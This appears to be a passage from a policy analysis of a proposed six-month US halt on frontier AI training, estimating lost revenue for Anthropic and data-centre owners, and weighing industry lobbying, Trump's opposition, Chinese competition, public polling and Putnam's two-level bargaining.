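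A pause would have mixed effects on tax revenue. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, according to Mint. If they all live in California and nearly all of that money is profit, the state would collect about $233 million at its top income tax rate of 13.3%. A fall in AI share prices would reduce such revenue. But federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment as soon as they start using it, so buying fewer servers would raise their taxable profits at first.

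### An illustrative cost of six months

The example below applies assumed growth rates to Anthropic's actual revenue. It makes these assumptions:

- The halt lasts two full quarters and stops training and new releases at every American developer.
- Anthropic earned $17 billion in the quarter before the halt, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.
- The company goes on selling its existing models.
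- Its computing bills stay the same, and the government pays it nothing.

| Case | Quarterly growth without a halt | Quarterly growth during a halt | Revenue lost in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 10% | $6 billion |
| Middle | 30% | None | $17 billion |
| Severe | 45% | Falls by 10% | $31 billion |

In the middle case, Anthropic would earn about $51 billion without the halt and $34 billion with it. In the severe case, customers move to foreign or open models. If American developers together have three times Anthropic's revenue and the halt affects them in the same way, they would lose between $17 billion and $94 billion. The losses would continue after the restart because the next models would arrive late.

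Anthropic could afford this, though investors would be disappointed long before it ran out of money. It had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, before the listing brought in more, and even the severe loss is less than a quarter of that.

If officials idled the data centres too, Anthropic would lose all its revenue, which over six months would be between $34 billion with no growth and $60 billion with growth of 45% a quarter. It would still have to pay its costs, which were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, or $35 billion over six months at that rate. The SpaceX agreement could add up to $19 billion, depending on how much of it the third-quarter costs already included. Anthropic could pay the total of $35 billion to $54 billion from its June reserves if lenders did not demand early repayment. A smaller company that had borrowed to buy its chips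 might fail.

The owners of the data centres would lose money as well. If half to four-fifths of the four largest companies' 2026 spending buys AI equipment, and that equipment lasts four to six years, leaving it unused for six months would waste $30 billion to $73 billion of its value. This estimate excludes equipment bought earlier and the losses of hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on AI services. A government that wanted its halt to last should therefore let inference continue, which Barnett recommends partly because it would make the halt politically easier.

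### Lobbying and campaign money

Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. He argues that the people who end up running these companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from it. He also warns that companies could use their own AI systems to influence public opinion, and cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

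One of his examples of lobbying is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. When it started in August 2025, the group said it had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That figure is not its final spending on the 2026 elections.

The industry could afford to spend much more to end a halt. In the middle case above, Anthropic loses about $92 million in revenue a day, so ending the halt two days early would bring in more than Leading the Future's entire starting fund. Revenue is not profit, but the comparison suggests that past election spending is a poor guide to what companies would spend to end a halt.

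AI companies do not all support the same candidates, however. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A halt might unite the industry in opposition, since it would cost every developer money, but some would object less if China joined.

Elections would not threaten a halt soon. Americans have just voted in the 2026 midterms and will not choose another Congress or president until November 2028. A six-month halt that began in spring 2027 would end more than a year before that vote. Trump also cannot run for president again. Until the 2028 election, pressure would come mainly from donors, members of Congress and opinion polls.

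### Trump's position and the fear of China

Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI development, from the signing he cancelled in May to his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in November. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Because he would have to give the halt order himself, his refusal is a bigger obstacle than anything investors have done so far.

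Trump's administration nevertheless accepted commercial losses for security when it issued the June export order. He may therefore object less to interrupting a company than to any policy that looks like falling behind China.

The fear of falling behind has some basis. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-month halt by the United States alone could use up half or all of that lead.

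Most voters would not follow such estimates, but they would hear about an impressive Chinese release. In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model triggered a sell-off that cut Nvidia's market value by about $590 billion in one day, and Trump described the model as a wake-up call. A similar release during a one-sided halt would hurt share prices and give opponents of the halt an example to cite.

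### Why a halt might hold

The public is more favourable to a halt than the president is. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. The poll followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, so support might fall if the next few months brought no more incidents.

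A question about whether development "should be paused" also leaves out how long the pause would last, what it would cost and whether China would join it. Some supporters would change their minds if their pension fell. Supporters may also be less committed than the companies, which would think about the halt every day. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, just over 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, according to Nolan. One protest is weak evidence, but the turnout was small given that half the country says it supports a related cause.

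Public support for a pause might last longer if people did not notice its drawbacks. Nixon's 1971 price freeze was popular, and he won re-election by a landslide the next year. The public lost patience with controls in 1973, when goods such as beef became scarce. A halt on training would not take away anything people already use, whereas idling data centres would cause shortages on the first day.

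In a more recent example, Governor Abbott of Texas lost in November after freezing data-centre approvals, but the opponent who beat him wants to keep the freeze. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, and the freeze did not apply to AI models themselves. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that voters will always punish a politician for restricting the industry.

Some leading developers have also asked for binding rules. Amodei wants a regulator to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved too. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety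 Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*, 2026).

After these statements, the companies would find it awkward to claim that any limit would ruin them. But they asked for rules that a developer can satisfy by making its models safer, which would not be enough to satisfy a diplomatic halt. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if that plan fails. A halt that covered this research would interrupt the plan that investors had just invested in.

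A joint halt would relieve companies of some competitive spending and might also slow the fall in prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. But companies would still have to pay most of their computing bills, and cheap Chinese models would keep pushing prices down unless their developers stopped improving them too.

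### Bargaining at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics: The Logic of Two-Level Games* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes diplomacy as bargaining at two levels, with a foreign government and with people at home. He calls the set of agreements that people at home would accept the "win-set". The two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. Approval at home need not be a formal vote, so here it could include Congress renewing the Defense Production Act or companies choosing not to fight an order in court.

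Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how long American developers should pause before Chinese developers do the same. China wants at least one month. If Congress and the companies would tolerate three, the two governments can agree on anything from one month to three, and China will press for three. If domestic opposition hardens and they will accept only one month, that is the only possible deal. The American negotiator then gets better terms because he can truthfully say he can't offer more. But if Congress and the companies won't accept even one month, the talks fail.

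Domestic resistance to a pause can strengthen an American demand that China stop too, but only if Beijing believes the resistance is real. Chinese officials can read American polls, so they would doubt a claim that voters reject every kind of pause. They would more readily believe that Americans won't accept a one-sided halt for long. Trump's own refusals are less useful, because a president can change his mind.

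The same resistance makes American promises less reliable. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a deal because it cannot get it approved at home, rather than by choice. If a president promised a six-month halt and Congress let the supporting law expire after three months, Beijing would get only half the halt it had bargained for, even if the president had meant to keep the promise. Beijing might therefore offer less for a six-month promise than for a three-month one that it trusted.

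A negotiator can also change what people at home will accept. If China stopped its developers on the same day, American companies would worry less about losing customers, and opponents of a pause would lose their best argument. President Kennedy won Senate approval of the 1963 nuclear test ban by 80 votes to 19 after promising military leaders that underground tests would continue and that the laboratories would stay ready to resume other tests. A president seeking an AI halt could similarly let companies save their unfinished training runs and keep their research teams together.

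### When pressure would end a halt early

A one-sided halt would be in danger as soon as a Chinese company released a model clearly better than the American ones. The president might then have only days or weeks before Congress and the companies forced him to lift it. Without such a release, a halt that left customer services running could probably last about 90 days. By six months, many companies would have reported two quarters of disappointing growth, and estimates of the Chinese threat would be much worse.

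Idling the data centres would shorten that time drastically. Hospitals and banks would complain within hours, and without a visible emergency, the government would struggle to justify cutting off their service for the sake of talks. Financial trouble would develop more slowly, but it could end even a halt limited to training if a heavily indebted company missed a payment and lenders stopped financing other companies. Officials could reduce this risk by offering loans before the halt began.

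Unequal treatment could also undo a halt. If officials exempted one developer, or took months to punish one that had secretly restarted, the others would demand permission to resume, and their investors would support them. Stalled talks would create similar pressure at each renewal date, since the president would be asking companies to bear another three months of losses when the first three had produced no progress.

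A mutual halt with inspections could last longer than any of these one-sided halts, particularly if it followed a serious AI accident. Voters would have a recent reason to accept the halt, and companies could not point to a Chinese competitor that was still training. Support for the halt would probably disappear within days if inspectors found a large secret training run in China.
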